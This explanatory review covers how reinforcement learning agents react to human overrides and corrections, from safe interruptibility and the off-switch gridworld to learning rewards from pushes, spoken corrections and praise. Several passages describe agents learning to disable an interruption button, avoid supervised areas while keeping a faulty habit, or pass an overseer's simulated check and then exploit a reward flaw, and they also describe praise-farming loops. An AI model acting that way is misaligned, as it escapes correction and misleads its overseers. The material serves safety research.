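Langlois and Everitt (2021) give a more general account in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*. They start with a Markov decision process, the standard model of states, actions and rewards, and add a function P_A(a|π, s), the probability that action a takes place in state s when the agent's policy is π. They call the result a modified-action Markov decision process.

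The model distinguishes the chosen policy π from the executed policy, which P_A produces from π. Without overrides, the two are identical. P_A can depend on the whole policy, not just the current choice, so the model also covers an overseer who tests the agent in a simulation before letting it act.

What an agent learns depends on which of the two policies its algorithm uses to predict the future. Q-learning and Sarsa both estimate action values, but they move their estimates towards different targets:

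Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: Q(s, a) ← r + γ Q(s′, a′)

In both, a is the executed action and s′ is the next state. Q-learning assumes the best action will follow, whatever actually happens next. Sarsa uses one particular next action, and with overrides there are two candidates. Empirical Sarsa uses the executed action, while Virtual Sarsa draws one from the chosen policy. Virtual Sarsa is the same as Safe Sarsa, which Orseau and Armstrong had proposed earlier.

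Direct reward maximization works without action values. Evolution strategies, for example, try many variants of a policy and favour those that collect the most total reward.

Suppose a delivery robot receives a reward of 1 on reaching a loading bay, and the discount factor is 0.9. The short route takes two steps and passes through a corridor halfway, while the long route takes four steps. Without overrides, the short route is worth 0.9 and the long one 0.9³ = 0.729. If an operator stops the robot in the corridor half the time, ending the attempt without a reward, the short route is worth 0.45 on average.

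In the corridor, moving forward is worth 1 and standing still is worth 0. Q-learning uses the higher value, so its estimate for the short route is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Empirical Sarsa averages over the actions actually taken, so its estimate is 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 0.45. The table also shows what changes if the operator stops the robot as it sets off on the short route instead of in the corridor.

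| Learner | Short route, stops in the corridor | Route taken | Short route, stops when setting off | Route taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.9 | Short | 0.9 | Short |
| Virtual Sarsa | 0.9 | Short | 0.9 | Short |
| Empirical Sarsa | 0.45 | Long | 0.9 | Short |
| Direct reward maximization | 0.45 | Long | 0.45 | Long |

Empirical Sarsa accounts for later overrides but not for an override of the current action. Its value for setting off on the short route is therefore the expected return when the robot actually sets off.

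Langlois and Everitt prove that these patterns hold in general. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to the best policy for a world without overrides if the agent keeps trying every action in every state during training. Empirical Sarsa converges if its equations have a solution, but sometimes they have none. The proofs assume a separate table entry for every state and action, so they don't guarantee these results for agents that use neural networks.

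### Why "on-policy" and "off-policy" do not settle it

An on-policy algorithm learns the value of the policy it is following, while an off-policy algorithm can learn about a different one. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) expected this distinction to determine how an agent responds to overrides. In their off-switch task, an agent has to pass through a cell where it has a 50% chance of being interrupted and held in place until the episode ends. It can take a longer path to first step on a button that disables the interruption. A2C, an on-policy algorithm, learned to use the button, but Rainbow, an off-policy descendant of Q-learning, did not.

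Virtual Sarsa is on-policy but still ignores overrides. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies are also on-policy, and they respond to overrides differently from each other. The response depends on the algorithm's assumption about what will happen next, while "on-policy" describes only where the training data comes from.

What an agent learns from an override also depends on which action the program records. Rainbow ignored the interruptions only after Leike and colleagues changed its code to record the action actually taken instead of the one the agent had proposed. If the program pairs the proposed action with the outcome of the override, the override looks to the agent like part of the environment. Moving forward in the corridor would then appear to succeed only half the time, and a delivery robot using Q-learning would take the long route.

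An agent's indifference to changes in its actions can be harmful when those changes are not deliberate overrides. In another task by Leike and colleagues, an agent can drink whisky on its way to some gold. The whisky earns a small reward but makes most of the agent's later moves random. Langlois and Everitt ran four algorithms on simplified versions of this task and the off-switch task. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. An algorithm can behave well in both tasks only if its designer decides case by case which changes count as overrides and records the actions accordingly.

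### Agents that learn a policy directly

There is less theory about PPO, which trained many of the agents that learned shortcuts. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether algorithms that search for a policy directly could easily be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt tried REINFORCE, a simple ancestor of PPO, in a game that tended to carry out the actions the policy made least likely. REINFORCE learned a different policy from the other four algorithms and earned slightly less than Q-learning (−0.54 compared with −0.46), for reasons they did not work out.

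Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, adapted PPO for a simulated drone that flies through traffic while a supervisor sometimes takes over. During an override, the drone's network keeps proposing actions that nobody carries out. Ordinary PPO would reinforce or discourage these proposals according to how well the supervisor's actions turned out. The researchers therefore set the advantage to zero on overridden steps:

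Ã(t) = A(t) if the agent is in control, and 0 otherwise

This prevents the agent from being credited or blamed for the supervisor's actions, but it probably does not make the agent indifferent to overrides. The value estimate is still trained on the whole flight, and the advantages of earlier actions still include any reward later lost because of the override. An agent trained this way could therefore learn to avoid the corridor, much like Empirical Sarsa. Conrad and colleagues did not test for this.

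They were studying a different effect, one that occurs without any further learning. The memory in the drone's network keeps updating during an override, based on manoeuvres the network did not choose. After the drone regained control, its memory held less usable information about the task, and it was more likely to collide with other aircraft. Networks that received a signal when the last action had not been their own did better. The best design reduced collisions after an interruption by 74% compared with a standard network trained with the same kinds of interruptions, and it flew just as well without interruptions.

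### Ignoring the override or avoiding it

A teacher who overrides an agent to correct a learned bias faces a dilemma. If the agent is indifferent to overrides, it does not learn from them that someone objected, but if it responds to them, it may learn to avoid being overridden while keeping the bias.

Suppose the operator stops the delivery robot because it drives too fast in the corridor, but would never stop it if it drove slowly. Driving slowly adds one step, so the short route at low speed is worth 0.9² = 0.81.

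Q-learning assigns a value of 1 to driving fast in the corridor and 0.9 to driving slowly, so the robot keeps speeding however often the operator stops it. Empirical Sarsa also favors driving fast in the corridor, because it ignores overrides of the current action. But it predicts the stops when choosing a route, so the robot takes the long way round and never learns to slow down.

Under direct reward maximization, speeding through the corridor has a value of 0.45, taking the long route 0.729 and driving slowly 0.81. The robot learns to drive slowly, as the operator wanted, but only because this is the highest-value way to avoid the stops. If driving slowly added three steps, its value would be 0.9⁴ = 0.656, and the robot would take the long route, where nobody checks its speed.

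Langlois and Everitt demonstrated a more worrying version of this in a small game. The agent chooses whether to act in a simulation or in reality, but 10% of the time it ends up in the one it didn't choose. In both, it can complete a task or exploit a flaw in the reward. Completing the task earns 0 points in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 and 3. Whenever the agent reaches reality, an overseer first checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If it would exploit the flaw there, the overseer aborts the real attempt and the agent loses 3 points.

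All 100 training runs of each algorithm ended with the same policy. The average rewards below follow from the rules of the game.

| Algorithm | Place chosen | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |
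| Intended policy | Reality | Completes | Completes | 1.8 |

None of the algorithms learned the intended policy. Q-learning and both forms of Sarsa started with it because of how the program broke ties, but then moved away from it. The evolution strategy found a policy that passes the overseer's check and exploits the flaw afterwards. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low scores, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious to the overseer. They designed the game to bring out differences between the algorithms, so the results don't show how often larger systems would find a policy like the evolution strategy's.

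The dilemma is less severe when the reward is right. Q-learning doesn't account for the teacher's intervention, but it still learns from the rewards that the teacher's actions earn. In LazyEnemy, a teacher who takes over the paddle and follows the ball wins points that an indifferent agent can learn from. Such an agent has no reason to change in Kangaroo, where the reward favours punching monkeys. Orseau and Armstrong's definition assumes a correct reward function.

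Agents can also learn from overrides of other agents. In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues describe two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes control to brake, but not when Bob's car is close behind, for fear of a collision. Braking slows both cars, so Bob's car learns to prevent it by following too closely, and Adam can no longer brake safely when there is snow on the road.

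Each car also learns from how the other behaves, so making each car's algorithm safely interruptible on its own would not solve this problem. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that removing interrupted experience from the data can solve it for agents that learn separately, if they receive a signal when an interruption occurs. The remaining data has the same transition probabilities as data without interruptions.

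### Teaching the fault separately

*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) notes that preventing harm and giving the agent something to learn are separate roles. A designer could therefore avoid the dilemma by making the agent indifferent to the override and using another signal to teach it about the fault.

That signal could be a penalty for the action the agent proposed. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), which concerns programs that replace unsafe actions automatically, describes constant penalties and penalties proportional to the size of the correction. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes training on two records of each override, one with the proposed action and a penalty, and the other with the replacement action and the reward it earned. However, the penalized record still contains the outcome of the override, so the agent can learn to avoid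 the override as well as the fault.

For the delivery robot, the program could instead record only executed actions for Q-learning and keep a separate average of the penalties for each proposed action. Suppose each stop for speeding carries a penalty of 0.4. The operator stops the robot half the time, so the average penalty is 0.2, and the value of driving fast in the corridor falls from 1 to 0.8. Driving slowly is still worth 0.9. The robot therefore slows down and stays on the short route, which is worth 0.81, while the long one is worth 0.729.

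This fails if the penalty applies only where the operator is watching. If driving slowly adds three steps, even a large penalty in the corridor will only send the robot to the long route, where it can still speed without penalty. The penalty would need to apply there too.

A penalty alone is also too vague an objective. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, studied agents that learn from a simulated supervisor's emergency stops, with no task reward. If the supervisor stops every action that differs from the best one, only the best policy avoids all the stops, but if the supervisor prevents only one specific mistake, many policies avoid being stopped, including useless ones. In a simulated moon landing, the supervisor stopped the craft when it descended too fast near the ground. With RLIF's penalty for causing takeovers, the craft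 learned to stay away from the ground.

Their own method, RIFT, also penalizes departures from the policy the agent had before the correction. It maximizes the expected value of

Σₜ γᵗ [−φ(sₜ, aₜ) − ω D(π(sₜ) ‖ π₀(sₜ))]

where φ is the probability that the supervisor steps in, π₀ is the earlier policy, D measures how much the action probabilities of the two policies differ, and ω sets how much this difference counts. The agent changes what provokes interventions and otherwise tends to keep its old behaviour. With RIFT the craft learned to land. RIFT also coped better than RLIF when the stops came late, as they would with a human supervisor.

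RIFT depends on the earlier policy containing useful knowledge of the task. When Pronovost and colleagues started from a policy that had learned only to avoid interventions, which landed successfully almost half the time, RIFT barely changed its success rate. This dependence is a drawback when correcting a learned bias, though they did not test it. The earlier policy is the biased one, so RIFT would preserve any part of the bias that the supervisor failed to interrupt, along with the policy's skills.

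Protecting the controls solves only part of the problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends override mechanisms that operate outside the agent's reasoning and that the agent cannot tamper with. These would keep an agent from disabling its off switch, but they would not stop the delivery robot from taking the long route, because it does that without touching the switch.

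An automatic overseer could check far more of the agent's behaviour than a person can. In one of the Atari games in *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), however, a model trained to replace the human overseer worked at first but failed late in training. Leike and colleagues suggest training a reward model from human feedback, which could teach the agent that disabling any interruption mechanism is bad, even one it had never been shown. The reward model would have to infer the teacher's objection from a limited number of corrections. A teacher who keeps stopping a delivery robot in the corridor, for example, might object to its speeding or to its using the corridor at all.

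## Inferring what the person meant by a correction

When a teacher stops a delivery robot in a corridor, the stop is a clue to the teacher's objective. Several methods estimate which objective would have led a person to make a correction, and the robot then plans its later behaviour around that objective. One push away from a laptop can keep a robot arm away from that laptop for the rest of the task, and from any other laptop it encounters. If the program misinterprets the push, the error affects the arm's later behaviour just as widely.

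### A push as evidence about the reward

Robot arms that work near people usually treat a push as a disturbance. The arm gives way, then returns to its planned path, and the person has to push again. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, treated the push as information about the reward instead. Their robot scores a path ξ by a weighted sum of its features:

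R(ξ; θ) = θ · Φ(ξ)

Here Φ(ξ) lists the path's feature values, such as the height of a cup above the table, and θ lists their weights. The robot is given the features but not the weights the person has in mind. When someone pushes the arm, a program smoothly bends the planned path, ξ_R, around the point of the push, keeping its start and end fixed. This gives a complete corrected path, ξ_H, to compare with ξ_R.

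To get from the two paths to the weights, the program needs a model of the person. It assumes a noisily rational teacher, who makes better corrections more often than worse ones:

P(ξ_H | ξ_R, θ) ∝ exp[R(ξ_H; θ) − λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖²]

The last term represents effort, and λ sets how strongly the person avoids large corrections. If two corrections take the same effort but one earns 1 more in reward, the person is about 2.7 times as likely to make the higher-reward correction.

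The program then looks for weights that favour the corrected path over the original without straying far from its current estimate θ̂. After some approximations, this means maximizing

θ · [Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)] − ‖θ − θ̂‖² / 2α

The maximum lies at a simple update, where α is the learning rate:

θ̂ ← θ̂ + α[Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)]

Suppose a robot is carrying a full cup too high, and a person pushes the arm down. The push lowers the cup's height from 0.8 to 0.4 but accidentally tilts the cup by 0.1. Height and tilt are both costs, so their weights are negative. The table uses a learning rate of 0.5 and made-up starting costs.

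| Feature | Change from the push | Change in cost | Cost before | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | −0.4 | +0.4α | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Tilt | +0.1 | −0.1α | 0.30 | 0.25 |

The robot will now carry the cup lower, as the person wanted, but it is also readier to spill.

Losey and colleagues first tested the update on tasks where only one weight was wrong. Ten people, all with technical backgrounds, corrected a robot arm that tilted a cup, carried it too high or moved it over a laptop. The researchers chose the objective and showed participants the desired path. People used significantly less force and spent less time pushing when the robot learned from their pushes than when it only gave way. On a seven-point scale, they rated the learning robot's understanding of the task at 5.1 and the other robot's at 1.7, but they did not find the learning robot more predictable.

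Because a robot that cannot learn is a weak baseline, the researchers also used a simulation to compare their method with one that kept the bent path without changing the weights. The learning robot avoided the laptop by itself after four corrections, while the other robot changed its path only near each push and needed more corrections.

The update requires a robot that plans with an explicit list of weighted features. The Pong agents have no such list, so a teacher could not use the update to stop them from following the opponent's paddle. The update suits a robot whose objective gives the wrong weight to something the teacher cares about.

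### Learning about one feature at a time

People find it hard to push a seven-joint robot arm in a way that changes only one feature. Losey and colleagues therefore tried a rule that updates only the feature the push changed most. In the example, the push changes height by 0.4 and tilt by 0.1, so the penalty on height rises and the penalty on tilt stays at 0.30.

This works only if the features have comparable scales. If the designers had measured tilt in units ten times smaller, the accidental tilt would have counted as a change of 1.0, and the robot would have learned only to spill. The researchers scaled their features to have the same sensitivity.

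In a simulation, a clumsy teacher tended to pull the cup towards their own body while lowering it. This teacher had to correct the robot during an average of 5.24 time steps with the ordinary update and 3.56 with the one-feature rule. The two rules performed the same with a perfectly accurate teacher.

Twelve participants used both rules on two tasks, after hearing how each worked, with mixed results. When the weights for height and tilt both started out wrong, the one-feature rule brought them closer to the intended values. When only the height weight was wrong, the one-feature rule protected the tilt weight but corrected the height weight less well than the ordinary update. This may be because an accidental tilt sometimes exceeded the change in height, so the robot learned nothing about height at that moment.

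In both tasks, the one-feature rule caused fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants reported less need to undo mistakes, but the rule did not significantly reduce the force they used or the time they spent pushing. The experiment also used only two or three features, so there were few that a correction could change by accident.

### Saying what the push was for

Another way to separate the intended change from the accidental one is to let the teacher speak while pushing. Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, combined the two signals. A language model reads the teacher's words together with a description of what the push changed. It picks out the features that the words concern, suggests a change to each weight, and gives its confidence in that suggestion. The program then changes the weight of each feature i by

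Δθᵢ = (σᵢ²ΔΦᵢ + μᵢ) / (Λᵢσᵢ² + 1)

where ΔΦᵢ is the change caused by the push and μᵢ is the change suggested by the words. The uncertainty σᵢ² is high when the words are vague. Λᵢ is the resistance to changing the weight, and it is high for features that the words do not concern.

Suppose the teacher says "keep it low" while pushing the cup down. Let Λ be 1 for height and 100 for tilt, σ² be 1 for both, and μ be −0.6 for height and 0 for tilt. The height weight then changes by (−0.4 − 0.6)/2 = −0.5, so the penalty on height rises by 0.5. The penalty on tilt falls by only 0.1/101, or about 0.001. Without the words, and with a learning rate of 1, it would have fallen by 0.1. If the words were vaguer, σ² would be larger and the height update would be closer to −0.4, the value from the push alone.

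In simulations with a robot arm, the error in the learned weights was 56% lower than with pushes alone, and in a simulated driving scene with a traffic cone and a puddle it was 87% lower. A version that used only the suggested change to update the weights did about as well. The simulated teachers' sentences closely matched the robot's features, which probably made this version look better than it is.

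Fifteen non-experts then taught a simulated car using a steering wheel and speech. They often gave instructions that did not correspond to any one feature, such as to move to the right lane. The combined method had significantly lower error than either signal alone. One person steered towards an obstacle by mistake while telling the car to stay away from it, and the spoken instruction prevented the wrong update that steering alone would have caused. Participants found the combined method more understandable than steering alone but not significantly easier to use.

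The method relies on the language model's confidence being accurate, which Abi Nader and colleagues assumed rather than tested. Processing a correction also took roughly three to six seconds, which is slow for a car.

### Corrections that belong together

Both the ordinary update and the one-feature rule treat each push as separate evidence, which can mislead the robot when a person cannot fix everything at once. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two robot arms carrying a full grocery bag to the wrong place. A person can push only one arm at a time. The first push moves one arm in the right direction but squeezes the bag, and the second moves the other arm and restores the bag's shape. Taken alone, the first push suggests that the person does not mind squeezing the bag.

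Their method scores a whole sequence of K corrections under each candidate objective θ:

D(θ) = Σₜ ρᴷ⁻ᵗ R(ξₜ; θ) − λ Σₜ ‖aₜ‖²

Here ξₜ is the path after correction t, aₜ is the force the person applied, and ρ reduces the importance of earlier paths. The program compares this score with D*(θ), the best score that any sequence of K corrections could have achieved under the same objective:

P(corrections | θ) ≈ exp[D(θ) − D*(θ)]

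An objective is likely if the person's corrections were close to the best ones for it. Someone who did not care about the bag's shape would have had little reason to push a second time to restore it, so that push makes an objective that ignores the shape less likely. Finding D* is slow, but the program can calculate it in advance for each candidate objective.

Nine people corrected two real robot arms carrying a bag, in five episodes each. The program had to identify the intended objective from three candidates. It was right 82% of the time when it considered the pushes as a sequence and 53% when it looked only at the final path. When it treated each push separately, it was right 31% of the time, about what random guessing would give (33%).

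In an online study with 15 participants, considering the sequence also helped when people had to correct two simulated robots. With a single robot, the final path was about as informative as the sequence, since people could bring that path close to what they wanted. The method helps mainly when a correction has to pass through a worse state to reach a better one. It also needs a short list of candidate objectives that includes the right one.

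### When the robot lacks the feature

Suppose the teacher pushes the cup away from a laptop, but the robot's only features are the cup's height and tilt. No weights on these features can represent what the teacher wants. The push still changes both features slightly, so the ordinary update adjusts their weights.

One safeguard is to estimate how well the known features explain each correction. The program's model of the teacher multiplies the reward by a number, β. A high β means the correction looks like a good way to achieve some objective the robot can represent, while a β of zero means it looks random. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) tested whether this estimate reveals a missing feature. Participants each pushed the robot once during a task, and the researchers recalculated β as if the robot knew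 only some of the features. β was close to zero when the push concerned an unknown feature. It was significantly higher on average when the robot knew the feature, but it varied widely because some people pushed more skilfully than others.

The robot can then learn less from corrections with a low β. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), this significantly reduced unintended learning from irrelevant pushes without harming learning from relevant ones. In the laptop example, the weights for height and tilt would barely change.

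The robot keeps moving over the laptop, so the teacher still does not get what they wanted. A low β does not identify the missing feature, and a clumsy push about a known feature could probably produce a low β too. The check could also miss the problem if moving away from the laptop always lowered the cup, because height would then explain the push and the robot would confidently learn the wrong preference.

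A teacher who can give corrections in words can supply the missing feature directly. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, which uses a language model to edit the robot's list of features after each spoken or typed correction. FLEX makes three kinds of edit in a fixed order.

1. **Add.** The language model judges whether the existing features can express the correction. If they cannot, it proposes a new feature and writes the code to calculate it.
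2. **Generalize.** It looks for a broader intention behind the words. After "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", distance from the laptop can become distance from any electronic device.
3. **Mask.** It removes features that no longer seem relevant.

The robot then learns the weights from demonstrations. The researchers compared FLEX with simpler systems in small navigation tasks, using simulated demonstrations. A score of 1 means the best possible path and 0 means the worst.

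| Method | Feature missing | Feature too specific | Irrelevant feature present | All three problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only adds features | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Only removes features from a full list | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Rewrites the list in one step | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| FLEX | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

In longer simulations with a robot arm, the simpler systems got worse over five corrections, partly because they accumulated irrelevant features. Each additional feature can match the teacher's demonstrations by chance, so repeated correction can create new shortcuts.

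Twelve people also gave typed corrections to a simulated arm. They rated FLEX significantly higher on performance, understanding of intent and avoidance of unintended consequences than the system that only adds features. FLEX again learned the intended reward by the end of the series when given the participants' corrections and experts' demonstrations on a real arm.

The language model fills gaps with common sense, which works less well for unusual preferences. Someone who cares only about their own laptop may end up with a robot that also avoids calculators. FLEX also doesn't use the teacher's words to infer the weights. If the robot already has the right feature and the teacher tells it to stay even further from the laptop, the request has no effect until a demonstration shows the greater distance.

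### Sentences that change only the movement

Words can also correct a robot without any inference about its objective. *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) studies large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. A person watches a failure and writes a sentence such as "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model converts the sentence into a direction, a size and a time window, and the program adds that movement to the robot's actions without changing the network.

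This works if the robot has the right target and plan but moves too far or not far enough. After the researchers moved a real robot's base, it succeeded in 10 of 30 attempts to pick up and place a familiar object. With a one-sentence correction for each series of ten attempts that had gone badly, it succeeded in all 30, and the result was the same in a second setting. With a new object, corrections raised the number of successes from 2 to 24 out of 30. The robot failed every time at folding a shirt and stacking boxes, with or without a correction, because it did not carry out the full plan.

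Errors of distance or force accounted for less than a quarter of the failing instructions in simulation. About half involved misunderstandings of position. For example, when asked for the middle bowl, the robot took the bowl in the middle of the camera image instead of the one in the middle of the row. This looks like a learned bias, and no single added movement can correct it in general, since the right movement depends on where the bowls are.

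A fixed movement can also spoil attempts that would have succeeded. In a microwave task, the researchers applied one correction to all 50 simulated episodes. It rescued 5 of the 9 failures but ruined 8 of the 41 successes. Most of their simulation results do not count this harm, because the researchers applied the corrections only after a failure.

Kwon and colleagues wrote the corrections themselves, so ordinary users might find it harder to judge their size and timing. The robot also learns nothing from the sentence, so each new task or change of surroundings needs another one. A correct update to the reward, however, could carry over.

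### When the teacher is wrong in a consistent way

The noisily rational model treats a teacher's mistakes as random. If a teacher always overestimates how close the cup is to the laptop, every push moves the cup further away than necessary. More pushes make the robot more certain that the teacher wants the extra distance.

In general, a program cannot learn both the teacher's biases and the reward from behaviour alone, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018. For any reward function, some way of planning would produce the observed behaviour. For example, a person who always chooses the best action for one reward behaves exactly like a person who always chooses the worst action for the opposite reward. The program therefore needs some further assumption to learn both.

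Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried two methods for learning a teacher's biases and inferring rewards. Both used a neural network to imitate the teacher's planning. The first learned how the teacher plans from 7,000 tasks with known rewards, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. The second had no known rewards and started by assuming that the teacher was close to optimal.

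The twelve simulated teachers moved around small grids with rewards and penalties. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and others misjudged risks. Half also chose their actions with random noise. The table shows how much of the maximum reward an optimal planner obtained using the inferred rewards.

| Method | Optimal teacher | Optimal teacher with noise | Average over 12 teachers |
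|---|---|---|---|
| Learns planning from known rewards | 86.9% | 91.4% | 89.5% |
| Learns planning, starting near optimal | 88.5% | 91.3% | 86.4% |
| Neural network that assumes an optimal teacher | 87.3% | 8.5% | 67.0% |
| Neural network that assumes a noisy teacher | 73.9% | 90.7% | 79.7% |
| Exact planning calculation, no learning | 98.1% | 8.7% | 71.9% |

Among the methods that used a neural network, learning how the teacher plans worked better on average than assuming it. But the network planned less accurately than an exact calculation, and Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss of accuracy outweighed the benefit of learning. The results support that conclusion for the six teachers without noise, where the exact calculation did best every time. It did worse with five of the six noisy teachers, and its average was well below that of both learning methods. The table has no exact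 calculation that allows for noise, which might have done better. The simulated teachers also gave many demonstrations of entire tasks, while a person correcting a robot may push it only a few times.

The more recent *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines when an observer can detect that a person is biased. It models a user who repeatedly chooses between options and learns from how well each seems to work. Suppose an option succeeds 40% of the time, but the user mistakes half of its failures for successes. To this user, it seems to succeed 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 70% of the time. Their choices follow exactly the same pattern as those of an unbiased user whose option really succeeds 70% of the time. An observer who sees only the choices cannot do better than guessing which kind of user they are watching, however long they watch. In a simulation, an observer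 who also saw the real outcomes could tell the two users apart.

A bias that depends on the user's beliefs can be easier to expose. A user with confirmation bias, for example, discounts failures of an option they already think is good. If the observer makes that option fail repeatedly, an unbiased user gives it up while a biased one keeps choosing it. In simulations, the two became easy to distinguish after 16 rounds when the observer also dictated the choices, and after 27 when it did not. This test cannot detect a bias that makes the user sometimes overlook successes but never failures, if the bias does not depend on the user's beliefs.

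Biechy and colleagues warn that even 16 failures in a row would frustrate real users, and they call for a strict ban on fabricating outcomes. They would test only people who consent, and only where little is at stake and the counter-evidence can be verified. They did not study people who correct robots. A robot that can measure whether its cup came close to the laptop would have some of the outcome information that their restricted observer lacks. It could show the teacher that measurement before learning from the next push.

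## Praise and punishment

People can often tell that an agent is behaving badly without being able to show it a better way. With evaluative feedback, the teacher watches the agent and presses one button for good behaviour and another for bad, which requires no skill at the task. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, cite an experiment in which an agent trained this way outperformed its trainers.

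A button press gives the algorithm only a number, and the designer has to decide what that number means. It could be a reward to maximize, a label on the action, or a comparison with what the agent usually does. The same presses can produce a good policy under one interpretation and a useless one under another.

### Praise as a reward

The simplest option is to add the teacher's feedback h to the reward from the environment. In Q-learning, the update becomes

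Q(s, a) ← r + h + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

where h is positive for praise and negative for punishment. The agent now tries to collect as much praise as possible over its whole future, which may stop it from ever finishing the task.

Suppose a teacher gives a robot +1 for every step towards a charging station and −0.5 for every step away. Reaching the station earns 10 and ends the attempt. With a discount factor of 0.99, pacing back and forth forever is worth

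1 − 0.5γ + γ² − 0.5γ³ + … = (1 − 0.5γ) / (1 − γ²) ≈ 25

This is more than twice the reward for arriving, so even a robot one step from the station does better by turning round. The teacher could prevent this by punishing steps away more heavily. With a punishment of −0.9, pacing is worth only about 5.5. A lower discount factor would also help, since pacing is worth less than 3 when γ is 0.9.

In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) found that people readily create such positive reward loops. In data from two earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers had given more praise than punishment overall, including several whose Tetris agents could hardly clear a line. Of these trainers, 19 had taught an agent to drive the underpowered car in MountainCar. The researchers used models of their feedback to train new agents to maximize the predicted praise. With a discount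 factor of 1, all 19 agents got the worst possible score, and with 0.99, 18 did. For every trainer, the agent with a discount factor of 1 collected more praise per attempt than the one with a discount factor of 0, so the agents had learned to collect praise without reaching the goal.

The original trainers had taught agents that maximized only immediate praise, so they had no chance to notice the loops and adapt. In a second experiment, people taught a simulated robot to find water in a small maze while it learned with a fixed discount factor. Higher discount factors again led to worse performance, and 86.6% of the trainers created positive loops. Some trainers did adapt by giving more punishment than praise, as most did when the discount factor was 0.99 or 1. People do the opposite with agents that maximize only immediate praise.

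Loops did much less harm when reaching the goal sent the robot back to the start instead of ending the attempt. In the charging example, a robot that keeps walking to the station would get at least +1 at every step, worth 100 in total, so pacing would no longer be the better strategy. In the maze, agents trained this way generally did well with any discount factor below 1. The improvement was smaller for agents that mostly update the values of states near their current one, as Q-learning does.

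Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that extra rewards of a certain form cannot create such loops, but people's spontaneous praise seldom has that form. RLIF, which penalizes the agent for causing takeovers, avoids them because it never gives a positive reward. It has the opposite problem, shown by the simulated moon lander that learned to stay away from the ground.

### Praise as a label on the action

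An attentive teacher has usually considered an action's consequences before judging it, so the agent may not need to add up future praise at all. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, built TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) on this idea. TAMER learns to predict what feedback each action would get and chooses the action with the highest prediction. In its simplest version, the prediction Ĥ is a weighted sum of features f of the state and action:

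Ĥ(s, a) = w · f(s, a)

w ← w + α[h − Ĥ(s, a)] f(s, a)

Here w is the list of weights and α is the learning rate. If the teacher gives more praise than predicted, the weights of the active features rise. TAMER does not update the weights when the teacher gives no feedback, because the teacher may have stopped paying attention.

Zhang and colleagues classify TAMER as a method that treats feedback as reward because its predictions act as a reward function. But TAMER plans only one action ahead, so it has no incentive to step back to earn praise later. The teacher therefore has to approve each step. An agent that has learned only which steps earn praise has not learned what to do when something blocks its usual path.

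Reaction time makes it unclear which action a teacher is judging. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) reports that people usually respond 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they are judging. A robot that acts every 33 milliseconds takes about 18 actions in that window. TAMER estimates the probability that the teacher was responding to each recent action. It then averages the actions' features, weighted by these probabilities, and uses the result in place of f(s, a) in the update. If all delays in the window are equally likely, each of the 18 actions gets about 5.5% of the credit.

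Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris, and by their third game the agents cleared an average of about 66 lines per game. Most fully automatic methods could clear hardly any lines that early, although the best later cleared hundreds of thousands. These results show that praise can teach a new agent quickly, but they don't cover agents with established habits.

Policy shaping also treats feedback as a label, but it allows for mistakes by the teacher. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, assume that each verdict of "right" or "wrong" is correct with probability C. If Δ is the number of "right" verdicts minus the number of "wrong" ones for an action in a given state, then

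P(action is right) = C^Δ / [C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ]

With C = 0.7, one "right" verdict gives a probability of 70% and three give 93%. The program multiplies this probability by the agent's own probability of choosing the action and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

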